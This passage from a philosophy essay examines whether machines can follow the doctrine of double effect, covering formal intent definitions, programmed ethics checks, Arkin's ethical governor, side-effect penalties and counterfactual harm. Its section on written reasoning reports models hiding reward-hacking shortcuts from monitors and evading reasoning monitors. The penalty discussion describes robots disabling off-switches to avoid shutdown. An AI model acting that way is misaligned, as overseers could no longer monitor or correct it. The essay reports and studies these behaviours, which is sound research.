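Formal definitions of intention do not solve the problem of closeness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply theirs to the looping trolley, where hitting one person stops the trolley before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the bystander who turns the switch intends to hit the person but not to kill him. If the model has one variable for both, the bystander intends the death. They suggest using one variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him. This is sensible, but it still requires a judgment about closeness, which the formal definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

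Quinn's version of the doctrine is less vulnerable to this problem because he asked whether the agent's plan involves the victims, and the bystander intends the collision on both models.

The modeller also has to decide which alternatives to consider. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin his own new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well. A manufacturer could therefore make a car's intentions look better than they are by leaving the safest maneuver out of the comparison.

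*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law rather than philosophy. Under its definition, an algorithm directly intends a result if it had other options, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The aim may be implicit, which requires only that some other available action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by pointing out that someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny aiming to harm them.

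That gives the right result for the gunman, but the same clause would make the ordinary car intend to hit the dog, because the car could have hit the person instead, which was less likely to harm the dog. It would also make the tactical bomber intend the deaths near the factory, because he could have chosen not to fly. Ashton recognizes that a very cautious car might never drive, so the clause needs limits if engineers use it as a safety rule.

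Ashton also defines oblique intent, the legal category for side effects that are almost certain. Suppose someone puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane. The bomb may not go off, so the passengers' deaths are not almost certain when he plants it. But they are almost certain if the plane explodes, as he intends, so he obliquely intends their deaths. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton added this category to definitions of intent like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, because a narrow definition can excuse unacceptable results as unintended side effects.

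The doctrine of double effect cannot count harm as intended merely because it was foreseen, or it would treat a tactical bomber who foresees civilian deaths like a terror bomber who aims to cause them. A lawyer using that broader definition could agree with a philosopher about everything a machine did and predicted, and still disagree about whether it intended the harm.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

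Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem to make such tests unnecessary. The reasoning does sometimes match the behaviour. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had done so.

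However, models occasionally write a justification for an answer they reached in some other way, and training can make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used 61% fewer terms associated with shortcuts by the end of the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

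In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although it comes from one small run that did not produce any model Google released. Shielding the reasoning from the penalty may not be enough, though. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in toy settings, reports that when researchers penalised a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated, it stopped admitting this in its reasoning as well.

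In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google as saying that it avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. He says Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, although this somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks.

A targeting program could develop the same fault. If its trainers marked it down whenever its reasoning mentioned driving civilians onto a road, it might learn to stop mentioning the civilians while still planning to drive them there. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought it impossible to verify that a completely opaque system complies with the doctrine, since asking about its intentions means relying on an honest answer. Written reasoning is still useful evidence, especially when it reveals a harmful plan. When it reveals no such plan, an investigator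 should also change the situation and see what the system does.

### Acting for the right reasons

Many philosophers would say that none of this amounts to intention in the morally important sense. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and B. J. Strawser argued that a robot cannot make moral decisions for the right reasons. They thought moral judgment requires a capacity such as the ability to use moral imagination, to see certain facts as moral considerations, or to revise one's principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Robots have no such capacity, so they found it morally problematic to give robots work that calls for moral judgment. The ordinary car spares the person because of the −100 in its table, and it does not understand why a person's life is worth more than a dog's.

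The philosopher Linda Eggert describes such machines as having "agency without duties". They act largely independently, but they cannot recognise anyone's rights, so they have no duty to respect them. On the usual view, violating a right means breaching a duty, so it is unclear how a self-driving car could violate the rights of a pedestrian it kills. We can often say that the people who designed or activated the car breached a duty of their own. Eggert considers three ways of dealing with cases where the harm cannot be traced to any human breach.

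Eggert thinks that treating the pedestrian as unlucky, like someone struck by lightning, takes the pedestrian's rights too lightly, because a person whose rights are violated normally has a claim to compensation.

Or we could adopt a view Thomson once defended, that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This would give the pedestrian a stronger claim. But McMahan objected that boulders and tigers are not subject to moral constraints, and Eggert doubts that we can exempt machines from this objection without inventing a new kind of agency for them.

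The remaining possibility is to program machines to act as though they had duties. Eggert calls this the moral room approach, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who produces Chinese sentences by following a rulebook without understanding them. She objects that the machine would lack what she calls moral receptiveness. It would not perceive moral considerations as moral, reason about conflicts between them, or care about getting the decision right. She thinks receptiveness may be decisive when a court sentences someone, but not when a machine sorts recycling.

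Eggert's objection shows that a machine in the moral room is not a moral agent, but such a machine could still treat pedestrians well. Pedestrians have a strong interest in not being hit, and a car that reliably acts as though it had a duty not to hit them protects that interest, even if it does not understand what a duty is.

She also argues that the right principles for machines differ from those for people. A person may usually refuse to die to save five strangers, but a government has to value its citizens' lives equally, so it might have to forbid cars from favouring their passengers. Soldiers who kill innocent people may be partly excused because they acted under duress or knew too little, but a weapon cannot be excused, so she concludes that the rules for weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers. She adds that cars and weapons need different principles, since cars should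 minimise overall harm while weapons should attack only people who are morally liable to be attacked.

Her argument about soldiers is weaker than her argument about passengers. An excuse reduces blame without making the act permissible. If it was wrong for the soldier to kill an innocent person, forbidding a weapon to do so holds it to the same rule. The difference between cars and weapons might also come from applying one set of principles to two very different jobs.

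Eggert's most troubling case is a robot on the footbridge above the runaway trolley. Suppose it is wrong to push someone off the bridge partly because of the pusher's intention. If a robot has no intentions, that objection does not apply to it, and people might make a wrongful killing permissible by leaving it to a machine. Eggert suggests avoiding this by giving machines rules based on the rights of potential victims, such as a rule never to kill civilians. But we can also consider the intention of whoever put the robot there. Someone who stations a robot on a bridge to push people in front of trolleys has the same plan as someone who does the pushing, and uses the robot to carry it out.

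### The people behind the machine

Ashton describes *Quoine v B2C2*, in which the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind to examine when algorithms traded with each other on a cryptocurrency exchange. A fault left the exchange without its usual price data, and B2C2's program sold at about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set that price nine months earlier so that the program could operate safely if market data disappeared. The court reasoned that the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and therefore examined what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote it. Nobody had shown that he knew other traders would only ever accept the price by mistake, so the trades stood.

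That approach is less useful when a system learns its behaviour, because its programmer may never have thought of the plan it comes up with. The approach also leaves out the organisation that deploys the system and the person who uses it, and their intentions may differ from the programmer's.

Suppose a software firm built the program that recommends shelling the village, an army headquarters issued the program, and an officer approves the attack. The firm trained the program to delay enemy columns and never considered refugees. Headquarters knows from exercises that some of the recommended strikes will kill civilians, and accepts those deaths as a side effect of hitting supply routes. The officer reads the plan, sees that it works by filling the road with families, and approves it for that reason. Only the officer intends to use the villagers. Headquarters foresees civilian deaths, at least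 across many strikes. The firm did not foresee them, although perhaps it should have.

Suppose instead that the firm's engineers deliberately rewarded the program for driving civilians onto roads. The officer sees only a predicted delay of six hours and assumes that the shells will cause it by cratering the road. The engineers then intend to use the villagers to cause the delay, but the officer does not. Perhaps nobody intends this, because the program learned the tactic during training and no one noticed. The same villagers could die in the same way in all of these cases.

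The firm, headquarters and the officer each did something different, so it is a mistake to look for a single intention behind the harm. The doctrine applies to each act separately, according to what that agent intended and foresaw. What the program was doing still matters, because it affects what the officer is agreeing to.

The behavioural test can help even if the program has no intentions in the sense Purves or Eggert cares about. Analysts could run the program in a simulation where the families are certain to flee onto the road whether or not the village is shelled. If it no longer recommends shelling the village, then driving them out was probably the point of the attack. An officer who sees that result and approves the attack in order to block the road intends to use the villagers, whatever the firm intended. An officer who never sees the result may not intend this, but he may still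 be at fault for not asking how the plan was supposed to work.

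## Can the doctrine, or a rule against side effects, be programmed?

Mangan described his four conditions as a guide to prudent judgment, which a machine may not have. To make software follow the doctrine of double effect, a programmer has to spell out what counts as a bad effect, an intention and a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did this in 2017, using a formal logic that can represent what an agent knows, intends and ought to do.

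### Five clauses and two trolleys

In their formalization, an action complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions.

1. No rule forbids the action. The program looks for a proof that the agent ought not to do it, and the action passes if there isn't one.
2. The action does enough good. The program adds up the value of everything the action starts, subtracts the value of everything it ends, and checks that the total is above a threshold, which must be greater than zero. It counts effects only up to a chosen time horizon.
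3. The agent intends at least one good effect.
4. The agent intends none of the bad effects.
5. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

The program can check intentions only if it already has a record of them. In the trolley simulations, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the agent an obligation to save the people on the main track, and a rule of the logic turned it into an intention.

The program tests whether a bad effect is a means to a good one by removing every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checking whether the good effect still follows. For example, suppose someone throws a stone and a window breaks. Without the stone, the window stays whole, so throwing the stone was the means of breaking it.

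They ran the test on two scenarios in which a trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push a third person in front of the trolley, which kills that person and stops the trolley. Each death has a value of −1, everything else 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

Two people die if the agent does nothing, and one dies if it switches the trolley or pushes the third person. Either action therefore improves the total by 1, which is above the threshold. (The printed formula does not quite give this result, because a death that never happens is neither started nor ended, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each scenario both with and without the action.) No rule forbids either action, and the agent intends only to save the two people.

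Only the deletion test remains. If we remove the third person from the switch scenario, the trolley still goes down the side track and the two people live. If we remove the third person from the push scenario, nothing stops the trolley. The program therefore approved the switch and rejected the push.

The test largely avoids the problem of closeness because it deletes the victims, not just their deaths. Even if a terror bomber argues that he only needs the civilians to seem dead, he can't argue that his plan would work if there were no civilians. In this respect the test is more like Quinn's version of the doctrine than Mangan's.

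The test works badly when the good and bad effects fall on the same person. Suppose a driverless car saves its passenger's life by braking hard to avoid a lorry, but the braking bruises the passenger. If we delete the passenger, nobody is left to save, so the test counts the bruise as a means of saving the passenger's life and the program rejects the braking. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect" and that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an object.

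They also left out uncertainty, so their logic cannot describe an action that will probably hurt no one. And they thought a full version of the doctrine needs a further clause, requiring the agent to prefer a situation in which it did not have to act. Checking this requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in circumstances that do not exist, which is hard to compute, and they left it for later work.

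Other researchers had already written programs based on the doctrine. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, for instance, used counterfactuals to decide whether a harm was a means to an end. But the field is small. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviewed 60 papers and listed three applied frameworks for double effect, compared with seven for utilitarianism. Later research has dealt with ethical planning more generally. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) addresses decisions under uncertainty, and *Principles2Plan* (2025) uses a language model to help turn ethical principles into plans.

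### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a mistake they made with a program of this kind. The program controlled a smart home and used the doctrine to decide which actions were permissible. In the scenario, a fire breaks out in the dark. The home can turn on the lights, tell people to evacuate, do both, or do neither. People can see to leave only if the lights are on. Dennis and Fisher gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

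Turning on the lights and evacuating everyone has a total value of +9, but the program classified it as impermissible because one of its conditions forbade using a negative consequence as a causal means to a positive one. The lights being on counted as a negative consequence, and people needed the light to see their way out. The program therefore treated one unit of electricity much as the doctrine treats the death of an innocent person.

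The researchers could not agree on a solution at first. They now lean towards listing electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have no negative value, and the electricity use would be a side effect because it is not a means to seeing.

This would get people out of the house, but a terror bomber's programmer could do the same thing by listing "the civilians seem dead" and "the civilians are dead" as separate consequences and giving a negative value only to the second. The deaths would then be a side effect too. The program cannot distinguish the reasonable change from the excuse.

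I think a better solution is to

 restrict the clause to serious harms to people. The doctrine has never forbidden using up something of small value as a means to an end, and a surgeon may even amputate a leg. But somebody would then have to decide which harms belong on the list, and the program could not do that for them.

Dennis and Fisher's published simplified model seems to break another of its own conditions. It requires every intended consequence to have a value of at least zero, but it gives a value of −1 to the lights being on, which it lists as an intended consequence of turning them on. This supports their main argument that it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve a set of ethical rules. They recommend also checking particular scenarios, such as whether the home always evacuates its occupants in a fire, whatever the time of day.

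Researchers can check some properties of a program exhaustively. In another project, Dennis and Fisher's group programmed a robot with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank protecting humans first, obeying them second, and the robot's own survival last. They verified that the robot chose a plan that endangered itself only when every other plan broke a higher-ranked law. This proved that the program applied the ranking correctly, but not that the ranking was good.

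### Arkin's ethical governor

Ethical rules can also filter decisions made by other software. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed such a filter for armed robots, with funding from the US Army Research Office. It was meant to keep a robot's use of force within the laws of war and its rules of engagement (Arkin, 2008, *Governing lethal behavior*).

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, explains how the filter works. When the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor checks the proposal against a set of constraints. If it breaks one, the governor blocks it, notifies the planning software so it can look for another plan, and warns the operator. The wider design, as summarised by Arkin in a passage quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, also includes emotion-like functions that adjust the robot's behaviour after an unethical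 action, and a way of advising operators about who is ultimately responsible for deploying the robot.

Arkin's design allowed some attacks that would incidentally kill civilians, under the principle of double effect, but not when the robot's only justification was protecting itself. This fits Walzer's "double intention", his requirement that soldiers accept risk to themselves to spare civilians. That requirement is easier to impose on a robot, since an army can replace it. Walzer also requires a search for less harmful ways to carry out the attack, so a system that only blocks bad proposals would not fully meet his condition.

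A governor also depends on data from other systems. If they have misidentified a school as a barracks, an attack on the school may not break any constraint. And if the governor's only inputs are the target, the weapon and the expected deaths, it cannot distinguish a plan that requires those deaths from one that doesn't.

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he had handed in the project, had received little feedback, and did not know whether the Defense Department would use it. He told Robohub that he believed the approach would also work for service robots, and that his group was using a version of the governor in health care.

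### What engineers call a side effect

Engineers use "side effect" differently, usually to mean an unwanted change that the designers failed to mention in the machine's reward function. If a robot breaks through a glass door to fetch a parcel, an engineer may call the broken door a side effect, although breaking it was the robot's means of reaching the parcel.

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues warned that a reward covering one aspect of the environment may imply indifference to everything else, so a machine might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli quote this warning in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Because listing every bad effect in advance is impractical, they propose a general penalty, which they call attainable utility preservation.

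The idea is to give the machine some other goals, which it does not pursue, and to penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them. Let *Qᵢ*(*a*) be the total reward the machine could still expect to earn for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less. The penalty adds up the differences from doing nothing:

penalty(*a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(nothing)|

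The machine then chooses actions by this score:

score(*a*) = *R*(*a*) − λ × penalty(*a*) / scale

*R*(*a*) is the reward for the task itself, and λ sets how cautious the machine is. The scale is usually the sum of the *Qᵢ*(nothing), so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units.

The table applies the formula to the robot and the glass door, using invented numbers. The robot's other goals are keeping a storeroom cold, sorting parcels and staying charged. Each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing, so the scale is 30. The value of λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

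| Option | Task reward | Value of cooling, sorting, charging | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Break through the door | 1 | 0, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.78 |
| Go round | 0.9 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Go round and clear a jammed conveyor belt | 0.9 | 10, 20, 10 | 10 | 0.68 |

Without the penalty, the robot would break the door. With it, the robot goes round, even though nobody told it that doors matter.

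However, the penalty does not depend on whether a change is a means or a side effect. If the robot had broken the door by brushing against it on the way past, the penalty would be the same, because the storeroom would be just as hard to keep cold. The penalty also does not depend on whether a change is good or bad. Clearing the conveyor belt helps everyone, but it gets a lower score than breaking the door.

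Turner and colleagues deliberately penalised gains in a robot's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses. A robot that hides from people who want to switch it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

Turner and colleagues also had to decide what to compare each action with. If they used the starting state, the robot would incur a penalty whenever the hands of a clock moved. If they used a world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal would have a reason to throw it away afterwards, because the vase would have been thrown away in that world. They therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that step.

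Looking only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. In one of their tests, the robot would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. With their usual settings, disabling the switch gets a penalty of 1 before scaling under the one-step comparison, but 250 when compared with actually being shut down. The robot using the one-step comparison disabled the switch. They suggested simulating several steps ahead instead.

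In these small grid worlds, the method worked even when the other goals were random, and in one test five of them were enough. Random goals can work because many different goals depend on the same things remaining intact. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later got good results with a single random goal in more complex simulations (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020).

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents attainable utility preservation as a way to encourage cautious, reversible behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a simpler penalty on language-model agents that could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced its rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the overall share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the agents became safer partly by being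 less helpful. Telling them which piece of their code had caused a later problem seemed to help them find safer ways to grant favours.

### Comparing harm with what would have happened

A penalty on change also treats harm the machine causes much like any other disturbance. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) tried to measure harm directly and illustrated the problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

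The milder treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway and half of whom die of the disease. The harsher treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a program that ranks treatments only by recovery rate would rank them equally. Yet Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the milder one, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

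Their measure compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, in this case giving no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

*U* is how well things go for the person. Taking the maximum means that patients who do better than they would have by default count as zero, so their gains do not offset harm to others. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the milder treatment has a harm of 0. The harsher treatment kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1.

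A program can then subtract λ times the harm from the expected benefit to the patient, where λ is now the weight given to causing harm. With λ at 1, the milder treatment scores 0.8 and the harsher one 0.7. Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data. They found that a dose slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

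This measure captures the difference between killing patients and failing to save them, which is close to the distinction Foot preferred to double effect. It does not capture the difference between means and side effects. If a trolley is about to kill five people, turning the switch and pushing someone in front of the trolley both save five lives and kill one person who would otherwise have lived. On this measure, each action is worthwhile if λ is less than 4. A program that uses it will do both or neither, whereas many people accept turning the switch and reject the push.

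Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a different definition. An action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than some default level of well-being, and if it, rather than an alternative action, caused this outcome instead of a better one. In one of their examples, a drone bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants would all have been killed by rebels anyway. A simple comparison with doing nothing implies that the bomb did no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill anyone, and conclude that the refugees would have lived without the bomb. (Richens and colleagues have a more complicated version of their measure for such cases.)

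The definitions differ on the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate that the harsher treatment harms 20% of patients, because it kills that many, including any whom the disease would have killed later. They calculate that the milder treatment harms 16%, because it fails to save 20% of patients and, assuming the two treatments' effects are independent, 80% of those would have survived with the harsher one.

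It seems odd to say that a drug with no effect harmed a patient because a different drug would have worked. But Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, as it is for Richens and colleagues, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so avoiding harm would favour letting half the patients die over giving the harsher treatment. Richens and colleagues' program also counts benefits, so this objection is not decisive. In their scoring, doing nothing beats the harsher treatment only if λ is greater than 3.

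The choice of default matters just as much in Beckers and colleagues' own examples. They say that killing a healthy man for his organs would harm him, while refusing to kill him would not harm the five patients who need the organs. That is true only if the default for those patients is dying of their illnesses, because refusing would harm all five if the default were staying alive.

Whether causing harm seems justified also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another example, a driverless car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its occupant, Bob. The manufacturer considers only the fence and a worse collision, and argues that the car was justified in causing the lesser injury. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the vehicle. Beckers and colleagues use their model to show that the two sides disagree about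 which options the car had, but do not claim to settle the argument.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) showed that a rule to minimise the chance of harm can rank options in a circle. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can receive strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or nothing. Strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would end up with a worse option than it started with, by the same measure.

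The circle arises because the comparison counts a small setback as heavily as a death, and because the default changes each time the hospital adopts a new treatment. Richens and colleagues' measure avoids it if the default stays fixed, because each treatment then has a single score. Sawant and Stensrud's other objection is harder to answer. A trial can show how a patient does on one treatment, but not how the same patient would have done on another. In their example, the trial data show only that strong antibiotics leave somewhere between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment would.

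Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which trials can measure. Comparing averages gives a consistent ranking once someone has decided how good or bad each outcome is. But the original two treatments again rank equally, because both save 80% of patients.

The same difficulty affects decision aids. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts an aid as harmful when it leads experts to make a mistake they would have avoided on their own, and lets the user limit how often this happens on average. For a program that recommends military targets, the equivalent would be a strike on a school that analysts would have recognised without the program. To estimate how often that happens, an army would need to know what its analysts would have decided without the program, but it may have little evidence of this once they use the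 program every day.

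## Does it matter whether a harm is certain or only probable?

An army that relies on targeting software can at best estimate how often it will kill the wrong people. Philosophers' examples usually leave out this uncertainty. Kauppinen points out in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that the outcome of each choice in a trolley case is certain by stipulation, while in real life it almost never is.

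Suppose the commander who wants to destroy the rocket store can choose between two bombs. Twenty people live in the flats next door. The large bomb will certainly kill two of them. The small bomb will probably kill nobody, but it has a 10% chance of igniting a gas main and killing all twenty.

Someone who goes by expected value multiplies each number of deaths by its probability. The large bomb has 1 × 2 = 2 expected deaths and the small bomb has 0.1 × 20 = 2, so neither is better.

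How the two bombs compare in terms of rights depends on what those rights protect people from. If people have a right only against being killed, the large bomb is sure to violate two people's rights, while the small bomb has a 90% chance of violating nobody's. But according to *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024), many philosophers believe that we also have a right not to have risks imposed on us. In that case, the small bomb raises an issue about the rights of all twenty residents, even if the gas main survives.

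It also matters who would die. If the large bomb would kill the caretaker and his wife, who live nearest the store, they face certain death and have a much stronger objection to it than anyone has to the small bomb. If it would instead kill two of the twenty residents at random, each resident has a 10% chance of dying whichever bomb the commander uses.

Under the doctrine of double effect, the deaths are side effects either way, so the choice depends on proportionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Cataldo's list of five things the Catholic moral tradition considers when assessing proportionality, including how certain the bad effect is. The list doesn't include a rule for weighing certainty against the number of deaths. If we multiply the two, the doctrine gives the same answer as expected value. If a certain death needs more justification than this calculation implies,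 the small bomb is easier to defend.

Intuition may not settle the matter. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo studied people's judgments about similar choices, between rescuing more people with a lower chance of success and fewer with a higher one, and found that people differ significantly.

### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

Uncertainty is a more serious problem for theories that forbid something absolutely, as the traditional doctrine forbids intentionally killing an innocent person. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagined a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we aren't sure whether he is doing it on purpose. We may shoot him if he is, but if it's an accident, he is innocent and the prohibition applies.

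Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why every answer is awkward for an absolutist. If we may not shoot when there is any chance that the skier is innocent, we may hardly ever do anything, because almost every action has some tiny chance of breaking an absolute rule. If we may shoot unless we are certain he is innocent, the prohibition is useless, because we are almost never certain. The obvious compromise is to allow shooting only when the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold.

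Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. Two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will bury a group of people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. We may shoot either skier, whether or not we shoot the other. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. Shooting both therefore carries a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is above the threshold, so we may not shoot both even though each shot is permissible on its own.

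Two acts can each be permissible alone but have a bad result together. In one of Huemer's examples, cutting either the red wire or the blue wire will defuse a bomb, but cutting both will detonate it. Cutting one wire changes what happens when you cut the other, whereas shooting one skier has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

Huemer prefers an example about criminal trials, because many absolutists would allow us to shoot the skier even if the avalanche were an accident. Fewer people dispute that courts must never knowingly punish an innocent person. But any court system that convicts on less than total certainty will punish some innocent people, and the officials who set it up know this.

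Huemer argues that the doctrine of double effect doesn't avoid the problem of the threshold when someone deliberately harms a person who may or may not be innocent. The doctrine seems to help in the case of a pilot who doesn't know whether his bombs will kill civilians, since he can know that he isn't trying to kill any. A defender of the doctrine could answer Huemer that someone who shoots a suspected murderer intends to kill a murderer, not an innocent person. But a terror bomber could use the same excuse, because he needed to kill the people in the city to frighten their government, and his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To condemn him, we have to hold that it is wrong to deliberately harm people whom we have good reason to think innocent, and we then need a threshold for how good the reason must be.

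The same point applies to misidentification. If a strike on the rocket store kills people in the flats, their deaths are a side effect because the commander wasn't aiming at them. But if software mistakes a farmer for a fighter and the commander orders a strike on him, the commander is aiming at the farmer. The killing is then not a side effect, even though he didn't intend to kill an innocent man.

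### Does the total risk matter, or each person's?

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold. They argue that the paradox disappears if the prohibition is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 4% risk of being wrongly killed, which is below the threshold. The 7.84% is the risk that at least one skier will be wrongly killed, and neither skier faces a risk that high.

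Huemer thinks this view has absurd results. Imagine a soldier in a just war who can end it, and save many more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% risk to any one person would forbid the shooting but allow the missile strike, because each innocent person in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

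A defender of individual thresholds could answer that destroying the city is wrong for another reason. The soldier knows he will kill innocent people, and his plan depends on killing them, so he certainly violates the prohibition. That seems right, but it means the prohibition can't be based only on the risk to each individual.

Another option is to apply the threshold to everything a person does, so that after shooting one skier we may not shoot the other. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of our 5% threshold. If the chance were just below that in each of a million trials, they would still convict about 50 innocent people on average. If each juror instead counted only the risks from her own earlier trials, a juror who had served before might need stronger evidence to convict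 the same defendant than a first-time juror would.

The threshold also looks arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold from a general principle of rational choice. We should reject an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, he has a ticket for a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach each level of value, so he must paint.

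This explains where a threshold might come from, but 50% is very high for a decision about killing. The argument would not protect a skier who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney also calls his own solution to the problem of combined risks "intuitively imperfect".

A version of the doctrine without absolute prohibitions doesn't need a threshold. Huemer suggests that if certainty that an act is of a forbidden kind gives us a reason of weight *W* against it, then a probability *p* gives us a reason of weight *p* × *W*. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that killing one innocent person as a means would require saving five hundred. A 4% chance of killing an innocent person as a means would then require saving 0.04 × 500 = 20. If each skier is about to kill 25 people, we may shoot either. We may also shoot both, because that requires saving 40 people and we would save 50.

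Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what made moral theories with firm prohibitions distinctive. That is a problem for an absolutist, but not for someone like Quinn, who claimed only that harm by direct agency is harder to justify.

### Are riskier killings worse?

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, asks whether the size of a risk still matters once someone has died. In one case, Allie is about to demolish a building. A search found no sign of anyone inside, so the chance that it is occupied is 1%. She goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped there. In another version, Allie hears a voice that could be a television, but the chance that someone is inside is 80%. She goes ahead and kills Bruce.

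Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is a more serious wrong, not just more blameworthy, when the killer thought it more likely. On his view, Allie wronged Bruce more seriously if she heard the voice, even though he died in both versions.

One of his reasons is about respect. If Allie goes ahead despite an 80% chance of killing someone, she treats avoiding that death as worth at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the commercial value of the demolition. If she goes ahead at 1%, she might value avoiding it at up to 100 times the commercial value. His other reason is about security. People have an interest in not depending on luck to stay alive, and Allie makes Bruce depend on it more when she is willing to accept a higher risk.

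Someone who agrees with Scanlon could reply that the argument from respect concerns how Allie made her decision, not whether the act was wrong. The argument from security is harder to dismiss, because Bruce's interest in being safe doesn't depend on what we think of Allie.

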